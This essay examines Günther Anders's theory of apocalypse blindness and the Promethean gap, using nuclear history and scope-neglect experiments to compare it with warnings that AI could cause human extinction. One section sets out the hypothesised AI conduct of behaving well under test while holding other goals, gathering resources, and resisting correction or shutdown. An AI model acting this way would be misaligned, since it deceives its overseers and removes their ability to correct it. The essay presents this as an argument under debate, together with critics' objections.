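# Günther Anders on blindness to nuclear apocalypse, and warnings of extinction by AI

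## Günther Anders and the two dangers compared

Günther Anders (1902–1992) was a German-Jewish philosopher who spent the second half of his life writing and campaigning against nuclear weapons. He argued that people had become able to end humanity but could neither imagine this end nor fear it enough to prevent it. Some AI researchers and heads of AI companies now make the similar-sounding claim that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone and that hardly anyone behaves as if this were so. An extinction warning is a public claim that AI could end humanity, made in order to change what people do.

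Two recent readers of Anders have already connected the bomb with AI, but neither tests the comparison. A reviewer in Public Discourse (2026) applies Anders's account of the bomb to the people who build AI, arguing that their inventions outrun any moral vision that might direct them. The reviewer's main evidence is an anecdote about technologists who left a conference before the philosophers spoke. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, is more careful. He leaves open whether technologies such as AI have outpaced people's moral and imaginative capacities, and he urges his socialist readers not to accept Anders's critique of technology without reservation.

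### The years before he could write

Anders grew up as Günther Stern in Breslau and Hamburg, the son of two pioneers of child psychology. As a teenager late in the First World War, he worked as a farm labourer in German-occupied France, where he saw wounded soldiers stagger back among truckloads of the dead. According to *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True* (Costello, 2014), a dissertation on Anders as an activist, he was a pacifist from then on.

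He took his doctorate under Edmund Husserl at Freiburg, in 1924 according to Dries (2019), though other accounts give 1923. Husserl had founded phenomenology, which begins with close description of how things appear in experience. Anders's mature essays begin that way too, with a radio set or a visit to a museum. He also studied with Martin Heidegger, who saw a person's relation to his own death as the key to human existence. Death is also central to Anders's nuclear writings, but there it is the death of the species. People had always died in a human world that went on without them, and Anders thought that the bomb meant they could no longer count on this.

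Anders could have had an academic career, but he turned away from it at the end of the 1920s because he took Adolf Hitler seriously when most of his colleagues did not. He organised a seminar on *Mein Kampf*, and his friend Hans Jonas later remembered him as the first in their circle to see Hitler as the greatest danger of the time. When he campaigned against nuclear weapons in the 1950s, he had already once warned of a catastrophe that educated people thought unworthy of their attention.

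Anders fled to Paris after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 and to the United States three years later. His marriage to the philosopher Hannah Arendt ended in those years. In America he lived on tutoring, occasional lectures and manual work, including a job in a Hollywood scene shop. In 1942 he wrote in his diary about a companion who hid his hands behind his back in front of the machines at a technical exhibition. Anders called the feeling Promethean shame, meaning embarrassment at the superior quality of the things people have made. It is a different idea from apocalypse blindness, though both appear in the same book and readers easily confuse them.

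Anders heard the news of 6 August 1945 on the radio in New York, at table with his wife's family. By his own account, he grasped almost at once that a new age had begun, but for years could write nothing about it. In an introduction of 1982, which the website Aphelis quotes in French translation, he dated his first shaky attempt to 1952 or 1953, well after his return to Europe. He had set himself an ultimatum and sat down under a tree in a garden to write a few sentences. In them he did little more than admit that he could not imagine what "we" had made. It took him some days to see that this admission was his subject. He concluded that Hiroshima could happen again precisely because people can produce things they cannot picture.

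The story suits the thesis rather well, and Costello treats it with some reserve. Anders had lectured on the mismatch between human faculties in the early 1940s, and his papers include a hasty list of reactions to the bombings, from the 1940s or early 1950s, that already contains the core of his later argument. The delay also had more ordinary causes. He had no university post, no major book in print and few contacts. When he returned to Europe in 1950, he settled in Vienna, his second wife's home city, where he was often ill and where there was not yet a movement against nuclear weapons. Still, the long silence matters, because Anders, a writer by profession, had tried to respond to the bomb, found that he could not, and built his philosophy out of that failure.

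### The nuclear writings in order

The first large result was Anders's essay on the bomb and the roots of apocalypse blindness. It closes the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (The Obsolescence of the Human), which C. H. Beck published in 1956. An English excerpt, *Reflections on the H Bomb*, appeared that spring in the New York magazine *Dissent*. In it, Anders divided history into three chapters: first all men are mortal, then all men are exterminable, and now mankind as a whole is exterminable.

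A year later he turned the argument into rules for daily life. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a West German newspaper, printed them in July 1957, and the English version opens with an instruction about waking up: the first thought of the day should be "Atom". Anders (1957), in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, addressed everyone, politicians and generals included, as equally incompetent to deal with the thing. (He gave the date of printing as 14 July and other sources give the 13th; the 14th was a Sunday, which speaks for the earlier date.)

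In 1958 Anders travelled to Japan as a delegate to the Fourth World Conference Against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs, and visited Hiroshima. His diary of the journey, *Der Mann auf der Brücke* (The Man on the Bridge), came out in 1959. His "Theses for the Atomic Age" came out the same year. It has a similar title to the "Commandments" and shares many of its ideas, but is a separate text. In the "Theses" he wrote that he had published his words to keep them from coming true.

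Also in 1959 he began to write to Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had taken part in the Hiroshima mission and had since broken down. They corresponded until 1961, when the letters appeared as a book in German and, under the title *Burning Conscience*, in English. The 1982 collection *Hiroshima ist überall* (Hiroshima Is Everywhere) reprinted the correspondence. By then Anders could say that practically everything he had written since that afternoon in the garden was a variation on one theme.

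By the early 1960s, English readers had the *Dissent* excerpt, the "Commandments" and the Eatherly letters, but not the book they depended on. Fuchs reported in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* (2017) that the book had still not come out in English. The University of Minnesota Press published the complete first volume, Anders's *The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025), in Christopher John Müller's translation on 23 December 2025, 69 years after the German original. Pollman, in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, calls it the first full translation. The second volume, published in German in 1980, has not yet appeared in English.

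Two of his terms carry most of the weight.

Apocalypse blindness is Anders's name for the inability to grasp and fear the end of humanity that people have made possible. Someone with this blindness may know all the relevant facts about the bomb but lack feelings in proportion to them.

The Promethean gap (in German *prometheisches Gefälle*, also translated as "gradient" or "discrepancy") is the distance between what people can produce and what they can imagine, feel and answer for. Anders thought that technology widened it daily and that it was one of the causes of apocalypse blindness.

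### What the hydrogen bomb changed

The bombs of August 1945 drew their energy from fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium nuclei. The power of such bombs has a practical limit, because too much of this material packed together starts a chain reaction prematurely. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to compress and heat a second fuel, made of heavy forms of hydrogen, until the nuclei fuse and release far more energy. Fusion fuel does not go off by itself, however much of it is in one place, so a designer can make the explosion bigger, in principle without limit, by adding more fuel and further stages. Fusion also releases fast neutrons. If the designer wraps the fuel in ordinary uranium, these neutrons split the uranium too, which adds power and a great deal of radioactive debris.

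Most people learned about the debris from an accident. On 1 March 1954, in a test code-named Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers had made an error, and the blast was at least twice as powerful as planned, roughly a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive dust drifted out of the cleared zone, and the authorities had to evacuate more than 200 Marshall Islanders. The dust also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and gave all 23 of its crew radiation sickness. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died after months of suffering.

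This is why extinction became a topic in the mid-1950s and not in 1945. A larger explosion by itself only destroys a larger area around the target. Fallout reached people whom nobody had aimed at, which naturally raised the question of what the fallout from hundreds of such bombs would do. Soviet nuclear scientists asked it within weeks. In an internal report of late March 1954, which Costello quotes, they wrote of an enormous threat of the end of all life on Earth. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, with other prominent scientists, published a manifesto saying that a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as Hiroshima's was now possible, and that a war with such weapons "might possibly put an end to the human race". Ordinary people worried about more immediate dangers, such as radioactive strontium in children's milk. The share of Americans who saw a real danger in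 the tests rose from 17 to 52 per cent between 1955 and 1957.

In the manifesto, the signatories wrote that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly" end the human race, and they added that no one knew how widely the lethal particles would spread. Anders, whose essay appeared the following year, wrote as though it were settled that mankind *is* exterminable. He also dated the new age from Hiroshima, although the physical case for extinction rests on the hydrogen bomb and its fallout. This difference in certainty may not matter much for his purposes, since he was writing about how people respond to a possible end of the world. It matters a good deal for a comparison with AI, where people disagree largely about whether extinction is a real possibility.

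### The argument that AI could cause extinction

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sets out the argument at book length, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) states it most bluntly. The argument's main steps are as follows.

1. AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. AI research is itself work of this kind, so the systems could speed up their own improvement, perhaps beyond the pace at which people can check the results.
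2. Nobody writes the goals of such a system down line by line. Developers train it: they adjust an enormous number of internal values until its behaviour scores well. A system can score well and still have acquired goals that differ from the ones its developers wanted, and good behaviour under test does not rule this out, least of all in a system able to recognise a test.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and more freedom to act, and harder to reach after someone has switched the system off. A capable system with goals that are not ours would therefore have reason to gather resources and to resist correction, without any malice towards people.
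4. If it is also better than people at planning, persuasion, computer intrusion and engineering, the attempt to correct it could fail, and fail for good. Humanity might then die because it was in the way, or because the system put to other uses what people need to live.

Critics dispute each of these steps. Some doubt that such systems are near, or that training will give them lasting goals. Others expect developers to find and correct bad goals while the systems are still weak enough for this to be possible. Still others point out that power over the physical world requires factories, energy and labour, which intelligence alone does not give a program. The argument fails if any of the four steps is false, so a person can accept that AI is dangerous in many ways and still think extinction very unlikely.

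The first step offers the most to measure. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The best AI score was about 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) put OpenAI's flagship model at 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard conditions. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) stated that, by the company's own measurements, its systems can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that over half of the successful tasks in the range of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, wrote in a September 2026 post on the pace of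 AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research, up from under 1 per cent in February. That figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Two questions about Anders and AI remain open, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is whether his diagnosis fits. It would fit if people who accept the case about AI still fail to imagine or fear what it describes because the effect is too large to take in. It would not fit if people are calm because they have examined the four steps and found one of them weak. The second question is whether the public, experts and governments of the 2020s have treated extinction warnings about AI as their predecessors treated Anders and his warnings about the bomb.

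## The gap between making and imagining

People in 1956 knew what a hydrogen bomb was and roughly what a war with such bombs would do to them, and they went on with their lives. In *Über die Bombe und die Wurzeln unserer Apokalypse-Blindheit* (On the Bomb and the Roots of Our Apocalypse Blindness), Anders attributed this to a lack of imagination, not to ignorance or strong nerves. One of the essay's two mottoes reads "Courage? Lack of imagination!" He thought people can do far more than they can picture, and picture more than they can feel, and that this gap had become large enough to kill them.

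He also told his readers that he would exaggerate. Everyone around him played down the bomb, and he reasoned that a true description had to overstate the danger by as much as the public understated it. Some of his numbers are therefore not measurements, and anyone who wants to test him has to work out what claim he was making with them.

### From mortal to exterminable

The first of Anders's three chapters of history, "all men are mortal", is the standard example of an undisputed truth. But during the Second World War, he wrote, being killed became the most common way to die, and people envied anyone who died of old age. Abel, whom his brother killed, replaced Adam, who died of old age, as the model of human finitude. "All men are mortal" had become an understatement in the extermination camps, because nobody there died a natural death.

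The bomb changed "all men are exterminable" to "mankind as a whole is exterminable". This is a difference in kind, because as long as only individuals and peoples can be killed, somebody is left to bury them, remember them and carry on what they began. Anders compared famous people to passengers who enjoy a great reputation on a ship that nobody on land has heard of. Their fame was never worth very much, but now the ship itself could sink. If it did, he wrote, the past would die a second time, and it would be as if nothing had ever been.

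Taken literally, this is false, because the Thirty Years' War took place whether or not anyone is alive to remember it. But Anders was describing a real difficulty, and he put it more soberly a few years later in the "Theses for the Atomic Age". He wrote the theses after a two-day seminar in Berlin in February 1959, for students who wanted a paper to discuss. The Students' Committee against Nuclear Armament had invited him, as Pollmann recounts in *The Second Death*. (A Spanish version, *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (2019), dates the first printing to 1960, not 1959.) Anders wrote there that it is hard enough to imagine that one loved person no longer exists, but at least the world in which that person is missing remains. Someone who tries to imagine the end of humanity has to imagine the world gone as well.

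Two things make the catastrophe hard to imagine, and Anders often did not distinguish them. One is the number of the dead. The other is that the loss includes everything that would have come later and everyone who could have noticed it. Psychologists have since studied both, with rather different results.

### What people can make, picture and feel

Anders began from the claim that making, thinking, imagining, feeling and taking responsibility have different capacities. People can plan and carry out the destruction of a city, but when they try to imagine the result, they get only a vague picture of smoke, blood and rubble. They can feel or take responsibility for far less. In short, he said, we can murder thousands, imagine perhaps ten dead, and mourn or repent one at most. He thought fear was limited in the same way. A person can fear his own death, but sharing the mortal fear of ten others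 is already too much for him, and at the thought of the apocalypse, as Anders put it, the soul goes on strike.

Anders did not regard the differences in reach between human faculties as a defect in themselves, since it would probably be biologically useless for all of them to reach equally far. The problem is that people can expand what they make and think almost at will, while imagination grows much less and feeling hardly at all. The Promethean gap therefore widens with every advance in production, even if people feel no less than their grandparents did.

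Anders thought the gap between making and imagining was more than the familiar contrast between abstract thought and concrete perception, because destroying a city is not abstract thought and imagining its destruction is not perception. In the "Theses" he went further and called perception a false witness. A man who looks out of his window sees that everything is in order, but with bombs of such range in the world, he learns almost nothing about his situation from what he sees and needs imagination to be realistic about it.

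Anders saw the same gap between knowing and comprehending. He granted that people knew the consequences of a nuclear war, but he thought their knowledge was closer to ignorance than to comprehension. In his view, some people call out "I know, I know!" mainly to avoid having to know any more. He thought that everyone lacked comprehension, the commander-in-chief as much as the infantryman. In the "Theses", he made this point against the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who, by his account, had credited the men at the top with a better grasp of the danger.

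In the "Theses", Anders called us "inverted utopians" because we cannot imagine what we produce, whereas ordinary utopians cannot produce what they imagine. He thought that this split between producing and imagining had replaced the older ones between spirit and flesh or between duty and inclination, and that it was worse because people do not feel it. A man torn between duty and inclination feels both of them pulling, but the part of him that helps to make bombs never meets the part that loves his children. Anders's example was a bomber pilot who, when an interviewer asked what he had been thinking about on his flight, said that he could not stop thinking about the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator. Anders did not name the pilot or give a source, and the story proves little anyway, since people's minds wander during all sorts of work.

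Dawsey counts four gaps in the book: between making and imagining, doing and feeling, knowledge and conscience, and the manufactured device and the human body. The last belongs mostly with Promethean shame. He also objects to the whole idea from the left, because if everyone shares the gap, whatever their rank, it obscures the question of who owns the machines and who profits from them. Anders anticipated part of this objection. He admitted that his own "we" was misleading, since most people had neither wanted nor planned the bomb, and he called talk of the "suicide of mankind" a splendid alibi for those who really controlled the bomb. But he explained their conduct by the same limits of imagination that he found in everyone else. He hardly considered their interests and profits, and on this point Dawsey's objection seems right.

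### When an effect is too large to stop the act

Anders believed that people feel too little about very large effects. "It is possible to mourn one victim of murder, not a million victims", he wrote in an essay of 1956. He also believed that the size of an effect makes the act easier. A person who plans to harm someone normally pictures the result, recoils and perhaps stops, but does not recoil if the result is too large to picture. Psychologists called a stimulus too small to cause a reaction "subliminal". In the "Theses" Anders proposed "supraliminal" for one too large to cause a reaction or to set off any braking mechanism. He had already described the idea, without the word, in a footnote to the 1956 essay, where he compared such deeds to sounds that people can produce but cannot hear.

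Anders's evidence was that killing one person is far harder than pressing a button that kills a hundred thousand. But these two acts differ in more than the number of victims. The man at the button is far away, sees no one, has orders and does a small part of a long job. Any of these could explain why he finds it easy. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes the German policemen who shot some 1,500 Jews at close range near the Polish village of Józefów in a single day in July 1942. Many of them were badly shaken, despite the large number of dead. Anders could answer that each policeman killed his victims one at a time, so each killing stayed within what a person can feel. He may be right, but then distance and the division of labour explain most of the difference between the two acts, and the number of victims explains less than he thought.

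How strong the claim is becomes clearer with some arithmetic. Suppose that concern grows with the logarithm of the number of deaths, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount:

concern = *k* × log₁₀(deaths)

If a person's concern equaled the base-10 logarithm of the number of deaths, it would be 5 for 100,000 deaths and 9.9 for 8 billion, roughly everyone now alive. Concern would only about double while deaths increased 80,000-fold. That would be a terrible mismatch, but the person would still worry more about the end of humanity than about the loss of one city, and could act on the difference.

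Anders claimed something worse, though he was not consistent about what. In the central passage he wrote that beyond its limit a faculty "no longer functions", or else can no longer register increases. If feeling stops registering increases, someone who hears that everyone may die is as alarmed as he would be about a city, which is too little but still some alarm. If feeling stops functioning, he is not alarmed at all. Elsewhere Anders wrote that inhibitions and fears shrink in proportion as deeds grow, which would make people *less* alarmed about everyone than about a city. The supraliminal requires one of the two stronger claims, that feeling stops or that it shrinks, because an inhibition that had only levelled off would still restrain people.

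### The historical roots

Anders considered the limits of feeling part of being human. They do not explain why people were so calm about the nuclear threat in the 1950s, because people in earlier centuries had the same limits and still panicked about the end of the world when a comet appeared. To explain the calm, he needed historical causes, and the first he named was the belief in progress.

A believer in progress sees history as endless improvement. Anything bad has merely not improved yet, and tomorrow it will belong to the past. History also has no end, since even a heaven would stop the improvement. Such a person therefore has, as Anders put it, no place in his mind for either part of a "bad end". Christians who expected the Last Judgment had been better prepared, because they had learned a fear greater than the fear of their own death. Anders thought this was closer to the fear that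 the bomb warranted than anything people had felt under dictators or in air raids. He wanted to explain how people had lost practice at such fear, not to revive the belief in hell.

Anders found the same blindness in how people treated ordinary death. American undertakers made up the dead to look alive, and cemeteries advertised along the highways as if they were holiday resorts. He read Darwinism as treating even the extinction of whole species as a service to life. People talked a lot about the future, but he thought their sense of it had shrunk too. He wrote, roughly, that we throw further than we can see. In 1956 the year 1967 counted as the future, but nobody could think of the people of 2500 as their great-grandchildren, although the bomb could affect them.

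An obvious objection to this explanation is that two world wars had already destroyed the belief in progress. Anders agreed that many people no longer held it, but answered that attitudes lag behind opinions, so we still are what we believed yesterday. That may be true, but it makes the explanation very hard to refute, since neither belief nor disbelief in progress counts against it. He also mentioned a much simpler cause, bad timing. The bomb appeared in the weeks when millions of people could go to bed without fear for the first time in years.

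Anders traced the other root of this blindness to modern work. An employee of a large firm does his part conscientiously but has no say in what the whole is for. His work itself counts as decent whether the factory makes toys or poison gas. Anders called this way of acting "medial", meaning neither quite active nor quite passive. He thought it trained people not to think about the purpose of what they were doing or how it would end.

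Anders also had a rule modeled on a German proverb: what I can do nothing about does not concern me. He applied it to the Germans who, he wrote, probably did know of the camps but never took it in, because it was clear from the start that they would do nothing about it. This explanation makes different predictions from the one about magnitude. If people are blind to an effect because they are powerless, giving them a vote or a petition might help them a great deal to see it, but it will not help if they are blind because the effect is too large. Anders held both views and did not ask which explained more.

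### Annihilation and nihilism

The last part of the essay turns from the people who do not see the bomb to the people who own it. Anders did not doubt that many of them were kind and decent in private, but he denied that this had any moral weight. In his view, they were decent only in the part of their lives that did not involve the bomb, and they had failed to become as monstrous as the bomb because they were too small for it.

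Anders asked what principle a thing carries in itself. A tool serves a purpose and disappears into it once the purpose is reached. The bomb cannot work this way, he argued, because even its smallest effect would be greater than any political or military goal, and it might end all goal-setting. Whatever its owner thinks, the bomb embodies the principle that everything may be reduced to nothing. In the nineteenth century, a handful of desperate nihilists doubted that human beings should exist. The people who control the bomb don't share this doubt, but they own a device that embodies it. Anders counted them as nihilists too, because possessing the bomb is already a threat to use it. Adapting Kant, he concluded that we should have only those things whose principles of action could also become our own.

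The argument moves too quickly from the bomb to its owner's beliefs. A government that keeps the bomb only to deter others from using theirs acts on a principle that can be stated and disputed, and that principle is not indifference to whether the world exists. Anders said outright that intentions stop counting when an effect is large enough, and he even reversed the legal maxim so that doubt here should count against the accused. But this is a rule for judging people and does not show what they believe. It is also hard to reconcile with his account of the gap, which portrays the same men as unable to grasp what they possess.

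### What experimenters have found

Scope neglect is the finding that people's concern, or their willingness to pay, hardly rises with the number of lives at stake. In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked shoppers in Atlanta how much their household would pay for nets to keep migrating waterfowl from drowning in open ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average offer by only a tenth.

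The result calls for caution, partly because Exxon paid for this research while it faced claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and it had an interest in showing that such surveys cannot put a price on damage to nature. Each person also saw only one of the three numbers and had nothing to compare it with. The questionnaire described the birds as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent and about 2 per cent of the population, which makes the three cases look more alike than the raw figures do. Even taken at face value, the result fits only the weaker of Anders's claims. People's feelings did not grow with the number of birds, but they did not shut down either, since people who read about 200,000 birds still offered $88. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist of judgment, and his colleagues later suggested that respondents pictured a single bird soaked in oil and based their offers on that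 image.

Research on human victims comes closer to Anders's subject and shares some of its history with him. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors in Hiroshima in 1962 and described in *Death in Life* (1967) how many of them stopped feeling within minutes of the explosion, though they saw clearly what was happening around them. Lifton called this shutdown psychic closing-off, and the lasting dullness that could follow it psychic numbing. He understood it as a defence, because people surrounded by so much death could not have borne to feel it all. The psychologist Paul Slovic took over the term "psychic numbing" for something milder and much more common, the indifference of people far away who read about mass death in the newspaper. These readers never begin to feel, so they have nothing to shut out, and this is much closer to what Anders meant.

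In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a grant of $10 million. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. People seemed to value each life less when more lives were at risk. That looks like numbness, though it could equally be a habit of thinking in proportions.

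Slovic's essay *"If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act"* (2007) sets out several curves that concern might follow as deaths increase. In one, concern flattens, as in the logarithmic example. In another, it rises at first and then collapses towards zero, which matches Anders's strong claim. The evidence for a collapse came largely from donations. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people $5 to fill in a questionnaire and then invited them to give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so the statistics had apparently weakened the sympathy people felt for Rokia.

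The evidence that concern collapses as the number of victims grows does not look secure, though it would be the best support Anders has if it were. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled the studies of single identified victims in 2016 and found only a very small average effect. Maximilian Maier and colleagues did not find the effect at all when they repeated the Rokia experiment in 2023. The evidence that concern flattens looks fairly secure.

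Unlike these experiments, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, 2019) was about the end of humanity. The research involved about 2,500 participants in Britain and the United States and used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people agree that the third is worst, but the question is whether the difference is greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit, who used 99 per cent, thought that the difference between the second and third was by far the greater, because extinction also destroys the whole human future.

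Most participants disagreed with him, and only 23 per cent judged the step to extinction to be the greater one. The share was 44 per cent for the extinction of zebras, and 47 per cent when the catastrophe left everyone alive but sterile. It was about half after a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and about three quarters when humanity would otherwise have gone on to a very good future.

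For Anders this is a mixed result. The participants were able to think about billions of deaths, and seem to have attended to them so closely that they forgot about the future. If only deaths count, the first 80 per cent weigh more than the last 20. They tended to miss the second obstacle, the loss of the world in which the dead would be missed. This is the difference between "all men are exterminable" and "mankind is exterminable", and Anders was right that people do not grasp it naturally. But a sentence or two in a questionnaire changed many answers, so the limit is hardly as rigid as he feared. That makes his proposal that people should train their moral imagination more promising. Some participants may also have missed nothing, since it is a respectable view in ethics that people who will never exist cannot lose anything.

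The participants were also giving their judgments on a screen, and someone can tick the box for "extinction is uniquely bad" without feeling anything. Anders would have called that knowing without comprehending, and the experiment cannot rule it out.

### A second route to the claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reached a similar conclusion from the psychology of judgment. His chapter *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008) reviews about a dozen known errors of reasoning, including scope neglect, and considers how each might affect people's thinking about catastrophes. For scope neglect, he cites the bird study and one by Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell, in which a risk from drinking water became 600 times greater but people's willingness to pay rose only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.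 From results like these he concludes that concern tends to follow the same logarithmic curve, rising by equal steps as the stakes multiply. He argues that this happens because a brain cannot release enough neurotransmitters to feel a thousand times the grief of one funeral.

He then goes beyond the experiments, suggesting that extinction puts people into a different mode of thinking, a "separate magisterium", rather than being just the next number on the scale. People who would never hurt a child hear about the end of the human species and say that perhaps it does not deserve to survive. This is close to Anders's soul on strike, and like Anders, he bases it on things he has heard people say.

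Yudkowsky does not cite Anders, and nothing in the chapter suggests that he knew of him. He cites experimental psychologists, and no full English translation of Anders's 1956 book existed at the time. The nearest connection is Slovic, whose work on emotion and risk Yudkowsky cites, and who took the term "psychic numbing" from Lifton's work on Hiroshima survivors. Anders and Yudkowsky therefore reached the claim separately, which is some evidence for it, but the experiments support only the modest version that both accept.

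Yudkowsky and Anders also want opposite responses to this failure of feeling. Yudkowsky considers it a bias that people who know about it can correct for by trusting the numbers over the feeling, whereas Anders distrusted the numbers more than the feeling.

### Governing what nobody can picture

People may not need to picture the end of the world to prevent it. No finance minister can imagine a trillion dollars, but ministries still draw up budgets. Engineers who have never seen a dam burst build dams to withstand a flood that comes once in ten thousand years. Laws, calculations and institutions exist partly because individual feeling is a poor guide to large numbers. If they can prevent catastrophe without anyone imagining it, the Promethean gap is a fact about psychology and not a threat to survival.

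In 1956, when computers were new and few people had seen one, Anders called them "electronic oracles" and thought that people were using them to get rid of their consciences. A computer weighs gains against losses, and it can compare only finite amounts. Once the end of humanity enters the calculation, it becomes a finite loss that a large enough gain could outweigh. Anders wrote that we are annihilated as mere quantities before anyone annihilates us in fact. The computer also calculates the best means to a goal without assessing whether the goal is right, and nobody who has begun to rely on it will assess that either.

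An example shows what worried him. If the end of humanity counts as 8 billion deaths, a one-in-a-million chance of it equals 8,000 expected deaths, and a policy that runs this risk but saves 10,000 lives counts as a net gain. Most people feel that something is wrong with this result. Treating extinction as an infinite loss does not help much, because every policy with any chance of causing it is then infinitely bad. Practically every policy in a nuclear crisis has some such chance, so the calculation no longer distinguishes reckless policies from careful ones.

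The history of the following years offers evidence for both sides. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, an American strategist, published a table of "tragic but distinguishable postwar states", which ran from 2 million American dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century. The table distinguishes 20 million deaths from 40 million, which feeling cannot do, and Kahn wanted his readers to see that the difference was worth planning for. He still did not conclude that the United States should give up its nuclear weapons, and the American and Soviet arsenals kept growing while specialists in both countries made similar calculations, which would not have surprised Anders.

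However, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, partly because the public was worried about fallout. Since the end of the 1950s, volunteers in St. Louis had been collecting tens of thousands of children's milk teeth so that scientists could measure the radioactive strontium in them. Parents could easily imagine this danger to their children and fear it, and nobody had to imagine the end of mankind for the agreement to be reached.

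## The commandments for the atomic age

Anders wrote the "Commandments" of 1957 as things to tell oneself on waking up, and they read more like a spiritual exercise than a political programme. He thought people already knew the facts about the bomb and that more facts would not help them, but that saying a sentence to themselves every morning might. In 1959 his wife, the American pianist Charlotte Zelka, translated the list so that he could send it to the pilot Claude Eatherly, and *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962) includes it among the two men's letters. Anders aimed most of the rules at a particular excuse for not thinking about the bomb.

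### Imagination, time and fear

The first thought of the day, "Atom", is for people who assume the world around them is stable. The second thought is that the apocalypse is our own work, "but we know not what we are doing". Anders borrowed these words from Jesus's prayer for his executioners, but left out the forgiveness. He blamed people for carrying on once they knew they had too little imagination, though not for the lack itself.

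Anders wanted people to forcibly widen their "moral fantasy", or moral imagination, which is the capacity to picture and feel the effects of one's acts. He thought they should repeat "We humans are smaller than ourselves" until the thought frightened them, and then try to break through a limit that only seemed unbreakable.

They also had to widen their sense of time. The communist governments planned decades ahead, so for them the future was already half present. Western governments made no such plans, but their bomb tests could still harm the health of people's grandchildren. Since everyone knew this, Anders called it criminal negligence to go on as before.

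The next rule, and the best known, is "Have the courage to be afraid." Anders thought that people of his time were unable to fear, and that the coward was the person who avoided the feeling. Many people in the 1950s believed that they lived in an age of fear and already had too much of it, but he considered this a cliché that conveniently kept them from being afraid of the right thing. In "Theses for the Atomic Age," he made fear a duty to others as well, writing "Frighten thy neighbor as thyself," a line quoted in The Brooklyn Rail.

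Anders asked people to feel fear in proportion to the danger. By his own account nobody can, since he thought that even ten other people's mortal fear was too much for one person, so the rule makes sense only as something to work toward.

### The department for the end of the world

Anders devoted one rule to a cause of this calm, the division of labour. People have learned from it that every problem belongs to somebody's department, and the bomb seems to belong to politicians and the military. Outsiders are not permitted to meddle, and they soon come to think that they have no duty to, and then that there is no need to. In the end they feel no fear, because they think that fear, too, is another department's job.

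Anders answered, "It is our business." He meant that we have reason to worry because the bomb can kill us. He also meant that nobody is competent to decide about the end of the world, so nobody can claim a monopoly on the decision. He called those who did claim it "Clerics of the Apocalypse".

West German readers had just seen an example. In April 1957, three months before the "Commandments" appeared, 18 leading physicists declared in Göttingen that they would take no part in making or testing nuclear weapons, and they advised the country to do without them. The signers included Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, and Werner Heisenberg. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer replied that the physicists lacked the knowledge to judge such matters.

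The rule conflates two kinds of competence, knowing about a danger and deciding whether to accept it. Some people know much more than others about how far fallout drifts or how a radar station can mistake the moon for a missile attack, and the public needs them. Anders relied on physicists and was in touch with some of the Göttingen group. But knowing how likely a disaster is does not give anyone the right to accept the risk for everybody else. On this narrower point, he seems only to have stated what most people believe about any danger that others impose on them.

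### Neither a weapon nor an experiment

Anders thought that people also avoid facing the bomb by classifying it as one weapon among others, which makes it look like a larger version of something familiar. Adenauer had done this that same April, when he told journalists that tactical nuclear weapons were nothing more than a further development of artillery.

Anders's rule is to refuse to believe that the bomb is a means to an end. His reason, which he had already given in 1956, was that the bomb's effect is greater than any end it could serve and would destroy that end as well. He recommended describing the bomb only by what it is not, as some theologians do with God.

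Hiroshima is an awkward case for this argument. The United States used two atomic bombs as a means to end a war, the war ended within days, and the victors survived to benefit. Historians dispute how much the bombs had to do with the surrender, but using them did not destroy the end they were meant to achieve. The argument holds for an all-out war with hydrogen bombs. To extend it to the use of any bomb, Anders must also claim that any use is likely to lead to such a war, which is plausible between two nuclear powers but much less so elsewhere.

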